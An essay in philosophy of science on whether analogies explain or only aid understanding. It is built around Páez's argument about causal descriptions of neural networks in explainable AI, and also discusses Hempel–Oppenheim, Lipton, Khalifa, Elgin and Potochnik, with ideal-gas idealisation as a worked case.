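# Analogy, scientific understanding and the truth condition on explanation

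## Explanation, understanding and analogy

People use analogies to show how something unfamiliar works by comparing it to something familiar. Teachers compare electric current to water in a pipe, and the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann studied gases by treating their molecules as hard balls. Such comparisons often help people understand. It is less clear whether they explain anything, because philosophers of science have mostly held that a scientific explanation must consist of true statements, and electric current is not actually water.

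Artificial neural networks, the computer systems behind most present-day artificial intelligence, are now a test case for the dispute. It is hard to say why a large network gave one answer and not another, and the field of explainable AI, or XAI, tries to supply the reasons. In *Axe the X in XAI*, the philosopher Andrés Páez argues that describing a network as a causal mechanism is only an analogy, which may help us understand the network but does not explain what it does. His argument relies on meanings of "explain", "understand" and "analogy" that are not quite the everyday ones.

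### Explanation as deduction from laws

Many later theories of explanation began as replies to the one that Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published in the 1940s. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, divided every explanation into two parts. The explanandum is the thing that needs explaining. The explanans is the set of statements that explain it. (Strictly, they kept the word "explanandum" for the sentence that describes the event, since one can deduce a sentence but not an event.)

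Their opening example is a mercury thermometer. Plunge it into hot water and the mercury drops for a moment before it shoots up. The drop is puzzling until one remembers that the glass warms first. The tube expands, the space inside it grows, and the mercury sinks; then the heat reaches the mercury, which expands far more than the glass did. Set out formally, the explanation looks like this:

| Part | Symbols | The thermometer |
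|---|---|---|
| Explanans: particular conditions | C₁, C₂, …, Cₖ | The thermometer is a glass tube partly full of mercury; someone plunges it into hot water |
| Explanans: general laws | L₁, L₂, …, Lᵣ | Glass and mercury expand by known amounts when heated; glass conducts heat poorly |
| Explanandum, which follows by deduction | E | The mercury drops, then rises |

Philosophers call this the deductive-nomological model, from the Greek *nomos*, "law". On this model, explaining an event means showing that it had to happen, given the laws and the conditions. The same argument, made beforehand, would have predicted the event. Hempel and Oppenheim also regarded such explanations as causal, in the rather thin sense that the conditions jointly cause the event if the laws guarantee that an event of that kind always follows conditions of that kind.

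They set four requirements. The explanandum must follow logically from the explanans. The explanans must contain general laws that are required for the deduction. The explanans must also have empirical content, so that observation or experiment could in principle test it. They admitted that this third requirement adds nothing, since an explanans that entails an observable event is already testable. Finally, the sentences of the explanans must be true.

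The requirement that explanations be true creates a problem for analogies. A valid deduction from true premises has a true conclusion, so the explanandum must be true as well. *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Páez, 2020) accordingly states that the factivity condition requires both the explanans and the explanandum to be true. Hempel and Oppenheim considered requiring only that the evidence strongly support the premises, but under that rule an explanation could be correct one year and incorrect the next.

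Few philosophers today accept the model as it stands. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Carl Hempel* recounts Sylvain Bromberger's objection that one can deduce a flagpole's height from the length of its shadow, the angle of the sun and the laws of optics, yet the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall. Cases like this persuaded many philosophers that deduction is not enough and that an explanation should cite causes. Causal theories keep the factivity condition. As Páez notes, they require an explanation to reveal the true causal structure behind the event.

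### Knowing and understanding

Hempel left understanding out of his theory of explanation. People may find a conspiracy theory deeply satisfying and a correct explanation unsatisfying, so the sense of having understood seemed to be a matter for psychologists. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) gives the philosopher Henk de Regt much of the credit for reopening the subject by distinguishing the feeling of understanding from understanding itself, which can each occur without the other.

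Understanding also differs from knowledge. One sip is enough to know that the coffee is cold. To understand why it is cold, in Páez's example, the drinker has to relate its temperature to the laws of thermodynamics. Understanding why a particular thing happened or is the case is called understanding-why. A good sign of it is being able to say what would have happened if conditions had been different. Someone who understands why the coffee went cold can say that a lid would have slowed the cooling and that a colder room would have sped it up.

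Knowing the cause does not by itself give a person this ability. Páez imagines someone who has often heard that greenhouse gases warm the earth but has never thought about how they do it. This person knows why the earth is warming but cannot say what would happen to temperatures if all human activity stopped, or after an eruption the size of Krakatoa's in 1883.

Objectual understanding means understanding a whole system or subject through how its parts depend on one another. Páez borrows the philosopher Stephen Grimm's example of the New York subway. A passenger could memorise every station on the map and still lack objectual understanding because they don't know which lines would fill up if one closed. Grimm treats understanding-why as objectual understanding on a small scale. Páez agrees, arguing that nobody can answer what-if questions about a single event without some grasp of the system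 it belongs to.

### Source and target

In an analogy, the familiar system is the source and the system it is meant to illuminate is the target. In *Models and Theories*, Roman Frigg adds two conditions that separate analogy from mere similarity. The source and target must be of different types, so a son who resembles his father is not analogous to him. People must also know the source better than the target. For example, when Christiaan Huygens compared light to waves in water, scientists knew a good deal about them and little about light.

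In *Analogy*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (2025) says that an analogy depends on two sets of elements sharing one system of relations, even if the elements have nothing else in common. One example is the habit of thinking about electric current as if it were flowing water.

In a closed loop of pipe filled with water, a pump keeps the pressure higher on one side than on the other, and this difference drives the water round. Similarly, a battery in an electric circuit keeps up a voltage, a difference in electrical potential between its two ends, which drives a current of electric charge round the wire.

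| Water pipes (source) | Electric circuit (target) |
|---|---|
| Pump | Battery |
| Difference in pressure | Voltage |
| Flow: litres per second | Current: charge per second |
| Narrow stretch of pipe | Resistor, a component that hinders current |

A pump looks nothing like a battery. They correspond because of what each does in its own loop.

Mary Hesse, whose work in the 1960s did much to make philosophers take scientific models seriously, sorted the features of an analogy into three groups, using terms that go back to John Maynard Keynes. The positive analogy consists of the known similarities. When an electric circuit is compared to water flowing through pipes, for example, a higher voltage gives a greater current, as a stronger pump gives a greater flow. In a single loop the same amount passes every point, so a lamp does not use up the current, just as a water wheel does not use up the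 water. The negative analogy consists of the known differences. Pipes are hollow and wires are solid, and water runs out of a cut pipe, whereas current stops when a wire is cut.

The neutral analogy consists of the features not yet known to be likenesses or differences. Water runs more easily through a wide pipe than a narrow one, and sharp bends in a pipe hold it back. A student who has just met the comparison may not know whether current runs more easily through a thick wire, or whether bends in a wire weaken it. Tests with a battery and a meter show that thick wires do carry current more easily, while bends make no noticeable difference. The width of the pipe therefore joins the positive analogy, and the bends join the negative. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models* points out, every neutral feature is in fact already a likeness or a difference, but people do not know which.

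Neutral features give analogies their use in research, because they suggest what to look for. The reasoning runs as follows: the source and the target share certain known features; the source has a further one; so the target plausibly has it too. Such an argument lends its conclusion some support and never proves it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives a notoriously weak example from the philosopher Thomas Reid. In 1785 Reid observed that the other planets, like the earth, orbit the sun and turn on an axis, and that several have moons, and concluded that it was not unreasonable to think them inhabited. The likenesses are real enough, but they do very little for the conclusion. (On Frigg's definition this would not even count as an analogy, since planets are all things of one type.)

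Hempel and Oppenheim held that a likeness has explanatory value only if it refers at least tacitly to general laws. The logician W. S. Jevons had claimed that every explanation consists in pointing out a resemblance, and that sometimes no law is necessary, as when an astronomer explains shooting stars by identifying them with pieces of a comet. Hempel and Oppenheim replied that this identification explains nothing without the laws by which friction produces heat and light. By that standard, the pipes could help to explain the circuit only if the comparison relied on some law.

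### Metaphors, idealisations and scale models

People often use "analogy" loosely for several related things, including metaphor. A metaphor describes one thing in words that belong to another, as in "time is a commodity", and leaves the listener to work out which features carry over. It usually rests on an analogy, but stating that analogy requires saying what corresponds to what.

An idealisation is a deliberately false assumption that simplifies a model, such as the assumption that gas molecules have no size or that a surface has no friction. Unlike an analogy, it doesn't bring in a second system. A physicist who ignores friction is still describing the same surface. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, writers on models now tend to use "idealisation" for simplifications built in from the start, which Hesse would have put under the negative analogy.

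A scale model is a copy of a thing in a different size. Engineers test a wooden aeroplane in a wind tunnel because it has the same ratio of wing to tail as the real aircraft, although it is made of a different material. Hesse also counted scale models as analogies. Frigg does not, because changing a thing's size does not change its type. The narrower usage is more convenient for asking how a description of one type of thing could be true of another.

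### How a neural network works

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function made up of many small steps. It takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each dot in a photograph, and produces numbers, such as a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". Between the two lie layers of units, which engineers call neurons after the cells of the brain. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the results together with a constant (the bias, *b*), and puts the sum through a non-linear function *f*, one whose graph is not a straight line:

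output = *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*)

A common choice for *f* turns negative sums into zero and leaves other sums unchanged. The result goes to the next layer. Because of *f*, the effect of one input can depend on the others. For example, in a unit with weights 0.5 and −1 and a bias of 1, raising the first input from 2 to 4 raises the output from 1 to 2 if the second input is 1, but leaves it at 0 if the second input is 3.

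A training program, rather than a person, sets the network's weights, which usually start as random numbers. It feeds in examples for which it already has the right answers, measures how far the network's output is from each answer, and calculates whether slightly raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error. It then moves each weight a small step in that direction and repeats the process until the errors are small. A large network has billions of weights, each set by a very long series of these small steps.

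People often describe such networks in terms borrowed from elsewhere, such as neurons that send signals and causal processes that lead to an output. These descriptions may well help someone see how the parts of a network depend on one another, as the pipes help the student understand the circuit. Páez thinks they can do so without being true of the network. Factivists would not accept this so easily, because they hold that understanding requires at least its central claims to be true. Non-factivists deny that understanding has any such requirement.

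## The argument that analogies help us understand but do not explain

Páez's position requires that people can understand something without having an explanation of it. Many philosophers deny this. In "No Understanding without Explanation", Strevens (2013) argues that to understand why a phenomenon occurs is to grasp a correct explanation of it, and that science offers no other way to understand it. If he is right, an analogy that explains nothing can give people at most the feeling that they understand. Peter Lipton (2009) took the opposite view in "Understanding without Explanation", from which Páez draws several of his examples.

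### Lipton's case for understanding without explanation

*The Role of Explanation in Understanding*, by Khalifa, reports Lipton's view that an explanation can give people four kinds of knowledge: what caused a thing (causation), that it had to happen (necessity), how it could have happened (possibility), or what it has in common with other things (unification). Lipton identified understanding with this knowledge rather than with the explanation that usually provides it. People could therefore gain understanding in other ways, just as, in Khalifa's comparison, burning wood is only one way of producing heat.

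Lipton considered only understanding why something is the case. If he had included skills, such as understanding how to sew, he would have easily found examples of understanding without explanation, but they would have proved little.

One of Lipton's examples is the orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system. Seen from the earth, Mars usually drifts eastward against the stars, but about every two years it drifts westward for a couple of months, which astronomers call retrograde motion. Anyone who turns the handle of an orrery can watch how this comes about. The earth moves on an inner, faster track and overtakes Mars, which seems to slip backwards, as a slower car does to passengers in the car passing it. Lipton held that a person could pick up this causal information by watching and still be unable to put it into words. Since he thought that an explanation has to be explicit, this person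 would understand retrograde motion without having an explanation of it.

He said much the same of a scientist who becomes expert with a complicated machine. Through long practice, she learns how each control affects the rest of the machine, including effects she could not describe to a colleague. Páez adds that handling a system reveals what states it can be in, and he regards the ability to put it into a new state on purpose as a sign of understanding.

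In *Scientific Understanding*, Höhl rejects both examples. Someone might mistake an orrery for a model of an atom, with electrons circling a nucleus. To learn anything about planets from it, the viewer has to work out which ball stands for what and which of the motions produces the effect, and by then the viewer already has an explanation. To answer the machine example, Höhl imagines two scientists, Amy and Bob, who use the same laser system equally well. Amy knows that a certain mirror position gives a clear signal because it puts the light beams in phase, so that they strengthen one another. Bob knows only that the other positions he tried gave a worse signal. Most people would say that Amy understands the laser better.

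They would be right, but Bob does understand something. He knows that the position of the mirrors affects the signal, and he can say what would happen if someone knocked one of them. Höhl also worries more generally that if a person cannot put any of her understanding into words, neither she nor anyone else can check that she has it. This seems too strong, because one could stop the orrery, ask the viewer to point to where Mars will appear next, and see whether she is right.

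Much of the disagreement depends on how broadly one uses the word "explanation". Lipton used it narrowly, as his example of necessity shows. Galileo considered the old view that heavier bodies fall faster. If that were true, a 10 kg weight tied to a 5 kg weight should fall more slowly than it would alone, because the lighter weight would hold it back. But the pair should also fall faster, because it weighs 15 kg. Since both cannot happen, the rate at which things fall cannot depend on their weight. Lipton thought that this argument lets us understand why that must be so, but that it is not an explanation, because it cites no cause. Höhl answers that scientists accept many explanations that cite no cause. She counts as an explanation anything that represents a phenomenon and gives reasons for some feature of it, including pictures and physical models. By that definition the orrery is an explanation,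 and a good analogy would seem to be one too. Höhl's list of the kinds of explanation that scientists use includes "analogue" ones. A reader who accepts her definition will therefore reject Lipton's examples, but will have no reason to agree with Páez that analogies do not explain.

Lipton's example of unification directly concerns analogy. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn had argued that scientists learn their trade from exemplars, which are solved problems such as the inclined plane or the conical pendulum. In his account, they then tackle new problems by seeing them as similar to the old ones, without a rule for what counts as similar. Lipton concluded that exemplars unify phenomena "by analogy, not by explanation", a phrase Khalifa quotes. Höhl objects that Kuhn regarded the solutions themselves as explanations. On her reading, a physicist who extends an exemplar to a new case extends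 an explanation to it.

The remaining category is possibility, where Lipton placed Darwin's analogy between selective breeding and natural selection. A pigeon breeder chooses which birds will mate, and over many generations the breed changes. Darwin argued that something similar happens in nature without a breeder. Páez, following Lipton, says that breeding differs from nature in many respects but illuminates how selection would work on a larger scale. Elgin (2010), in *Scientific Understanding*, a review of the volume that contains Lipton's essay, summarises his general point about possibility: we have some understanding of a thing once we see how it could have come about, even if it came about in another way. A reader who doubted that small differences between individuals could add up to much could see that they did when breeders selected for them.

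However, Gibson (2025) points out that many of Darwin's contemporaries took his analogy with breeding as evidence against his theory, because breeders had produced only new varieties and he wanted to account for new species. Gibson argues that the analogy supported the theory only once Darwin had revised what people believed about breeding. If so, it did not work merely by carrying familiar facts about breeding over to an unfamiliar subject.

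### Khalifa's reply

Khalifa grants that the people in Lipton's examples understand something without having an explanation of it, but he argues that they would always understand more if they had one. According to his Superior Explanation Thesis, whenever someone understands something without an explanation, there is a correct (at least approximately true) and reasonably good explanation that would provide all of that understanding and more. On this view, explanation is the ideal of understanding, and we should judge orreries and analogies by how close they come to it.

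He takes each example and finds something that the person with the explanation knows and the person without it does not. One of Lipton's examples of possibility is a rigged boxing match. Baker, the better boxer, has been bribed to fall down in the tenth round, but Able floors him with a lucky punch in the fifth. Someone who knows about the bribe but missed the fight understands something about why Able won, namely that he would have won anyway. Someone who also knows about the punch understands more.

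For the orrery, Khalifa imagines Andrew, who understands retrograde motion from the model but cannot put it into words, and Belle, who can do everything Andrew can and also say what is going on. Khalifa argues that Belle understands more, because knowing which words describe which causes is part of understanding. If someone objects that words should not matter, he replies that Andrew then has an explanation too. A mute man who describes a machine in sign language has surely explained it, and it is then hard to say why another man, who flips a switch to show a colleague how the machine works, has not.

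He treats analogies similarly. Someone who sees that a new problem resembles an old one either grasps the general pattern that both follow or does not. If she grasps it, even without being able to state it, she already has what an explanation by unification provides. If she does not, she would gain by learning it, because she would then know why the same solution works for both problems. The same reasoning applies to Darwin. A reader who knows only about pigeons sees how a species could change, but to know how it did change, she would need to know which variations the species had, how its members inherited them and which members left more offspring.

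Khalifa also points out that a good analogy can yield no understanding-why. Four is to number as D is to letter, but nobody learns from this why four is a number. On his account, knowing a correct explanation always gives a person some understanding, whereas knowing an analogy may not.

The reply is convincing for the boxing match but less so for Belle. She knows a fact about words that Andrew does not, and it is doubtful that this helps her understand planets any better than he does. Khalifa claims only that his survey of cases shifts the burden of proof, not that it is conclusive. In a later book, Khalifa (2017) defended a revised version of the view that understanding is knowledge of an explanation.

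Even if the Superior Explanation Thesis is true, it does little to weaken Páez's position. He claims that an analogy can help people understand a network, not that it is as good as an explanation, and Khalifa has conceded that people can understand things without an explanation. The thesis does give a reason not to settle for an analogy when a correct explanation is available, but it is unclear whether one is available for neural networks. Khalifa requires the superior explanation to be one that people could know, and he excludes any that would make superhuman demands. A complete list of a large network's weights and operations would be true, but nobody could grasp it. Unless there is a shorter correct description, a network is a counterexample to the thesis. Khalifa mentions a weaker position than his own, that some cases of understanding have no matching explanation because the correct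 one is unknowable. Páez in effect holds this view about networks.

Lipton's essay, though, only partly supports Páez. The four benefits are all kinds of knowledge, and nobody can know what is false. The sizes and distances of the planets in an orrery are badly wrong, but what the viewer learns from it about one planet overtaking another is true. Lipton thinks the viewer lacks an explanation because she cannot put her knowledge into words, whereas Páez thinks an analogy is not an explanation because it is not true. Lipton's examples show that people can understand without explaining, but not that they can understand by means of falsehoods, unless those falsehoods convey something true.

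### Páez's argument step by step

*Axe the X in XAI* is a reply to the philosophers Adrian Erasmus, Tyler Brunet and Eyal Fisher, who hold that the standard theories of explanation apply to neural networks as they do to anything else. One of their proposals is to explain a network's output by describing the causal processes that led to it, with artificial neurons that receive signals and pass them on much as nerve cells do. Páez rejects this in a short passage, which one can set out as follows:

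1. To describe a neural network as a causal mechanism is to draw an analogy.
2. Analogies are not truthful representations of their targets.
3. A scientific explanation must be truthful.
4. Therefore, describing a network as a causal mechanism does not scientifically explain what it does.
5. Such a description may still help people to understand the network.

His reason for step 1 is that everything that happens in a network is mathematical. When one billiard ball hits another, it passes on energy and momentum. What one artificial neuron passes to the next is a number, and in Páez's view no real causal interaction takes place between them. (He accepts that the electronic circuits that run the network are a genuine causal system, but thinks that nobody could match what happens in them to the steps of the calculation.)

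Step 3 is the factivity condition, which Erasmus and his colleagues also accept, so Páez is entitled to use it against them. Step 5 does not follow from the other four steps and depends on examples like Lipton's. Páez also cites the philosophers Mary Hesse and Paul Bartha, who both argue that analogies help people understand complex things.

The argument concerns explanations as descriptions that someone could give. People also use the word for the causes themselves, as when they say that the explanation of a fire was a faulty wire. In that sense, every output of every network has an explanation, even if nobody knows it, and Páez considers this true but trivial. But he denies that anyone can always give a truthful account of what produced the output.

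Step 4 is also narrower than the claim that nobody can explain a neural network, because it rules out only explanations that describe a causal mechanism. If Höhl is right that Galileo's argument explains something without mentioning a cause, then the mathematics of a network might explain an output in the same way. Páez separately objects to treating a network's weights as laws of nature, mainly because a list of weights describes a single object, whereas a law has to be general.

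### Two meanings of "not truthful"

Step 2 is ambiguous. It could mean that no analogy is wholly true of its target, or that no analogy is true of its target in any respect that matters to the explanation.

The weaker claim is easy to accept, since every analogy has a negative part. An electric wire, for example, is not a hollow pipe. But if this is all that step 2 means, the conclusion follows only if explanations have to be wholly true, and few explanations in science are. Páez himself provides counterexamples in his earlier paper, where he imagines an engineer who uses Newton's physics to investigate the collapse of a bridge. Newton's physics is strictly speaking false, yet it would be odd to say that the engineer could not understand why the bridge fell. Páez also imagines an economist who "successfully explains" a rise in inflation using a model that cannot be literally true. He offers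 these cases to show that understanding-why does not require strict truth. But he describes the economist as having explained something, so the cases count equally against requiring strict truth of explanations.

Suppose instead that an explanation has to be true only in the respects that matter. Step 3 is then much more plausible, but the conclusion needs the stronger version of step 2, which some analogies contradict. For example, a student asks why, when two identical lamps are connected one after the other in a single loop of wire, the second shines as brightly as the first. The comparison with water pipes gives a true answer, that the first lamp does not use up any of the current. The answer does not depend on the pipes being hollow, so it doesn't matter that wires are solid.

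Darwin's analogy, which Páez uses, is even harder to reconcile with the stronger claim. According to *Artificial vs. Natural Selection*, from the National Center for Science Education, an American organisation that defends the teaching of evolution, breeding and natural selection are forms of one process. Both require individuals that vary, and variations that are inherited and affect how many offspring an individual leaves. They differ only in whether people or natural conditions determine which individuals reproduce. In *Savage Selection* (2009), the historian D. Graham Burnett similarly argues from Darwin's text that Darwin presents a continuous range of slightly different instances of a single thing, and that this is not a true analogy.

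If they are right, what a reader learns about selection from pigeons is literally true of wild birds. Páez could reply that Darwin was then not using an analogy, and Frigg's rule that source and target must be of different types would support him. But Páez would then have to give up Darwin as an example of how an analogy leads to understanding. He would also have to accept that a comparison that looks like an analogy can be a plain description, and someone might say the same about causal descriptions of networks.

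So the argument fails as it stands. Step 2 is true only in its weak sense, and the conclusion needs the strong one.

Páez could repair the argument by dropping the general claim about analogies. A causal explanation works by citing causes, so if nothing in a network causes anything else, describing the network as a causal mechanism is wrong about the causes it cites as the explanation, even if the description is accurate in other ways. This argument is better, and it would be sound if its premise were true, but it depends entirely on step 1. Suppose that an engineer sets the output of one artificial neuron to zero and the network's answer changes from "cat" to "dog". If the first event literally caused the second, the engineer who says so is not drawing an analogy, and the shortcomings of analogies are no objection to her claim.

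### Replacing explanation with understanding

Páez had already argued in *The Pragmatic Turn* that explainable AI should aim at understanding rather than explanation in the philosophers' sense. His main reason is the factivity condition. Theories of explanation assume that researchers can find out how the thing they are explaining really works, and he argues that they cannot do this with an opaque network. Someone may know and truthfully state the network's general design and purpose, but this does not explain why it turned down a particular loan applicant.

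Another reason is that the people who use these systems are not scientists in training. A physics student should eventually master the best explanations in her field, but nobody expects a doctor or a parole officer who relies on a network to become a computer scientist. An account that satisfies the network's designers may be useless to them. Páez agrees with the computer scientist Tim Miller and colleagues, who complain that researchers tend to build explanations for themselves. He thinks that what counts as understanding a system must depend partly on who needs to understand it and for what purpose.

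He also argues that an accurate system and a clear account of its decision are not enough to make people trust it, since trust depends on their goals and on how much risk they will accept. This is true, but it is a weak reason for preferring understanding to explanation, because a patient may understand very well how a system reached its decision and still not want to risk her life on it.

If explanation is no longer the goal, other aids to understanding become acceptable. Páez's best example is the subway map. It misrepresents the distances between stations and the locations of the tunnels, which makes it easier to use than an accurate plan. But it would be useless if it didn't show the right lines, stations and interchanges. Páez says such a map must be accurate enough without being too accurate.

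In another example, the computer scientist Rich Caruana and colleagues proposed in 1999 that a medical system should report, with each new decision, the cases in its training data that it treats as most similar. If the system rates a patient as high risk, a doctor can then look at those earlier cases. Doctors already refer to case studies to justify a treatment, so the method suits the way they work. The method assumes that similar inputs have similar outputs.

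Neither example shows that falsehoods help people to understand. The map is true about the connections, which are what a passenger needs to know, and wrong only about things that do not matter to her. If the system really does treat the listed patients as the most similar, the list is true, and it falls short of an explanation only because it leaves out how the similarity led to the decision. Páez calls representations like the map "true enough" for their purpose, a phrase he borrows from the philosopher Catherine Elgin. He does not say why a description that is true enough to give understanding could not also be true enough to explain.

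Páez argues that if researchers in explainable AI go on using the word "explanation" for almost anything that makes a system easier to understand, it will cease to mean anything definite. This is a fair objection to calling a list of similar patients an explanation. It has less force against using the word for a description of how an output came about whose central claims are true. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez himself comes to regard it as "largely irrelevant" whether these aids are called explanations, as long as they make people understand.

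That makes it important to have a standard for understanding, and Páez looks for it in what people can do. Besides answering what-if questions, someone who understands a system may be able to repair it, improve it or even cheat it. The standard varies with the setting. Following de Regt, he notes that physicists in the seventeenth century found only pushes and collisions intelligible, but after Newton's success, those in the eighteenth accepted forces that act at a distance. Still, at any given time one can test whether a person meets the standard rather than relying on how sure she feels.

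Some popular methods do badly on such tests. Saliency maps highlight the parts of a picture that influenced a network's answer. In a study by Ahmed Alqaraawi and colleagues that Páez cites, the maps gave people very limited help in predicting the network's answers for new pictures. Jasper van der Waa and colleagues gave people advice from a system and told some of them what would have changed the advice. These people did no better than those who received no explanation, either at identifying the factor that decided the advice or at predicting the advice in new situations. People who received rules did better at identifying the factor, but not at predicting the advice. Páez concludes that users need to see how the parts of the system depend on one another, not just which features mattered. He thinks the best way to show them this is with simpler models built to imitate the network.

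A person passes a test of this kind by making correct predictions, so what she infers has to be true even if the model or analogy she used is not. Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski, from whom Páez takes much of his account, are factivists, and presumably regard wrong answers to what-if questions as a sign that someone does not understand. Páez disagrees, arguing that many of these answers are impossible to check because the situations they describe never arise. He asks only that the answers be consistent and fit what people can observe.

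## Whether explanation and understanding must be true

Páez's argument works only if explanations must be true but understanding need not be. Philosophers disagree about both claims, largely because much good science rests on assumptions known to be false.

### The case for requiring truth

The main reason for the factivity condition is that without it some famous failed theories would count as explanations. Páez mentions Ptolemy's astronomy, phlogiston theory and caloric theory. In the second century, Ptolemy put a motionless earth at the centre of the universe. To account for the retrograde motion of Mars, he had the planet travel round a small circle, or epicycle, whose centre travelled round the earth on a larger circle. On the inner part of the epicycle, Mars moves backwards faster than the larger circle carries it forwards, so from the earth it seems to reverse. Phlogiston theorists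 in the eighteenth century held that burning things give off a substance called phlogiston, and that a candle under a jar goes out when the air can hold no more of it. Caloric theorists thought heat was a weightless fluid.

Astronomers used Ptolemy's theory for more than a thousand years because it predicted the positions of the planets fairly well. One could set it out as Hempel and Oppenheim required, deducing the reversal of Mars from premises that include general statements about the circles. Their requirement that the premises be true is the only one it clearly fails. But Mars has no epicycle, so an epicycle cannot be the reason why Mars reverses.

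Understanding Ptolemy's theory, which is false, is not a counterexample to factivity, because understanding the theory is different from using it to understand the planets. Carter and Gordon, in *Objectual Understanding, Factivity and Belief*, remark that most high-school students have some understanding of the theory. A student who knows how Ptolemy's circles fit together believes something true about the theory.

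Epicycles and phlogiston do not exist, and the failure of the old theories that relied on them shows that an explanation cannot be wrong about the very thing it offers as the reason. It does not show that every statement in an explanation must be true, because it leaves open whether an explanation can cite real things and describe them somewhat inaccurately. Most of the recent debate concerns explanations of that kind.

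### Gases made of points

If someone pushes a piston into a cylinder until the gas inside has half the room, and the temperature stays the same, the pressure doubles. The usual explanation is that the gas consists of molecules that strike the walls, and in half the space twice as many of them strike each patch of wall every second. The ideal gas law expresses this in an equation:

PV = nRT

Here P is the pressure, V the volume, T the temperature in kelvin (degrees above absolute zero) and R a constant. The amount of gas, n, is in moles, and a mole is about 6 × 10²³ molecules. The law holds exactly for molecules that have no size and exert no forces on one another, but no real gas has such molecules.

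One can see where the false assumption enters by deriving the law. Sullivan and Khalifa (2019), in *Idealizations and Understanding*, give a common derivation from statistical mechanics, the branch of physics that works out how a gas behaves from how its molecules do. It begins with the partition function Z, a sum over every state the gas could be in, in which a state of energy E contributes e^(−E/kT), where k is a constant named after Boltzmann. If the molecules don't interact, each one has the whole volume to move in, wherever the others are. With N molecules, Z therefore grows in proportion to V multiplied by itself N times:

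Z = Vᴺ f(T)ᴺ

where f(T) depends only on the temperature. The pressure equals kT times the rate at which the logarithm of Z changes with volume. Since ln Z = N ln V + N ln f(T), that rate is N/V. So P = NkT/V, which is the ideal gas law in other symbols, because Nk equals nR. If the molecules attracted or obstructed one another, the places open to each would depend on where the rest were, and Z would no longer be proportional to Vᴺ.

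In 1873 the Dutch physicist Johannes van der Waals published an equation that allows for both the size of the molecules and the attraction between them:

P = nRT / (V − nb) − an²/V²

The constant b reduces the space in which the molecules can move, which raises the pressure. The constant a represents their attraction, which lowers it. For carbon dioxide, a is 3.640 litre² bar/mol² and b is 0.04267 litres/mol. At 300 K, about 27 °C, RT comes to 0.083145 × 300 = 24.943 litre-bars per mole. For one mole of the gas, the two equations give these pressures:

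| | In 25 litres | In 1 litre |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal gas law: RT/V | 24.943 / 25 = 0.9977 bar | 24.943 / 1 = 24.94 bar |
| Allowing for size: RT/(V − b) | 24.943 / 24.957 = 0.9994 bar | 24.943 / 0.9573 = 26.06 bar |
| Attraction: a/V² | 3.640 / 625 = 0.0058 bar | 3.640 / 1 = 3.64 bar |
| Van der Waals: size less attraction | 0.9936 bar | 22.42 bar |
| Excess of the ideal value | about 0.4% | about 11% |

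Twenty-five litres is roughly the space that a mole of gas takes up in the open air. There the two equations agree so closely that an ordinary pressure gauge would hardly show the difference. In one litre it would be obvious. (Van der Waals's equation is itself only an approximation, so the percentages compare the ideal gas law with a better model and not with actual carbon dioxide.)

The standard explanation of why the pressure doubles has a premise that is false of every gas, yet it works very well for thin gases. Taken literally, Hempel and Oppenheim's requirement excludes this explanation and many others. Potochnik, in *Abandoning Veritism*, adds the Newtonian explanation of the tides and the Mendelian explanation of the persistence of sickle-cell anaemia, both of which simplify the facts. Scientists keep using such explanations long after more accurate ones become available. Either explanations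 need not be true, or these can be read in a way that makes them true.

### Falsehoods that aid understanding

Catherine Elgin holds that understanding need not be true. She calls assumptions like the point-sized molecule "felicitous falsehoods". In *True Enough*, Elgin (2004) argues that they are useful because they share certain features with the facts and give people access to those features. She calls this exemplification and compares it to a paint sample. The sample card exemplifies the paint's colour, and customers don't assume that the paint shares the card's size or shape. Similarly, the ideal gas law exemplifies the relation between pressure, volume and temperature, and nobody who uses it properly concludes that molecules have no size.

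In a passage that Páez quotes, she writes that a model is "true enough" if it is approximately true, if it departs from the truth only in irrelevant respects, or if it fails only in cases that its users do not care about. The carbon dioxide example fits all three descriptions. The predicted pressure is nearly right at 25 litres, and the exact shape of the molecules is irrelevant to it. Someone who never compresses the gas to one litre has no reason to care that the law would be 11% out at that volume. The error does matter to someone who fills gas cylinders for a living, so the law is not true enough for that person.

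Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, argues that scientists *ought* to leave certain truths out, because too much information hides the pattern they are looking for. Her examples include a dripping tap. As a drop forms, the water above it narrows to a thread and breaks. Physicists treat the thread as a vertical line, since it is by then much longer than it is wide, and they ignore gravity. The simplified equations show why very different liquids have the same shape at the moment of breaking. A complete calculation would include the nozzle size, gravity and the liquid's changing speed, and its result would differ for each liquid and tap. Even someone who could do all these calculations might never notice what they had in common. Many people would accept idealisation as a concession to human weakness, but in a 2018 abstract, *Models in Scientific Understanding*, Elgin recommends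 idealised models even to an omniscient God.

Potochnik's earlier work attributed idealisation partly to the limits of the human mind, and Elgin thinks this undervalues idealisation. Nobody thinks scientists would give up calculus if they were cleverer. But Potochnik and Elgin disagree less than this suggests, since both hold that an assumption can help *because* it is false.

To show how, Potochnik separates an idealisation from the representation it makes possible. The ideal gas law should be, and is, approximately true of the gases it explains, but the assumption that molecules are points without forces need not be. Her main example comes from biology, where game theory helps to explain why organisms of different species cooperate. In the model, a strategy spreads in proportion to its success, whereas real traits are inherited through genes in much more complicated ways. A biologist could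 add the genetics, but the model would then be more accurate about one species and no longer apply to the many others, let alone to governments, which cooperate for similar reasons. In Potochnik's view, the false assumption also conveys that the details of inheritance do not stop the population from following the general pattern.

She argues that a truth condition makes several habits of scientists hard to explain. They keep idealised explanations even when they have more accurate ones. They also keep several accounts of one phenomenon and seldom try to merge them, and what they choose to idealise depends on what interests them. In North America, for example, mountain bluebirds settle in areas cleared by wildfire, and the more aggressive western bluebirds later drive them out. A biologist asking how the supply of resources draws the western birds in needs a different simplification from one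 asking why some of them stay at home.

These habits count against the view that science aims at as much truth as possible. They count less against the factivity condition, which requires that what an explanation includes be true, not that it include every truth. The two biologists could both be giving true answers. The persistence of idealised explanations is Potochnik's strongest point, because here scientists include something they know to be false when they could have avoided it.

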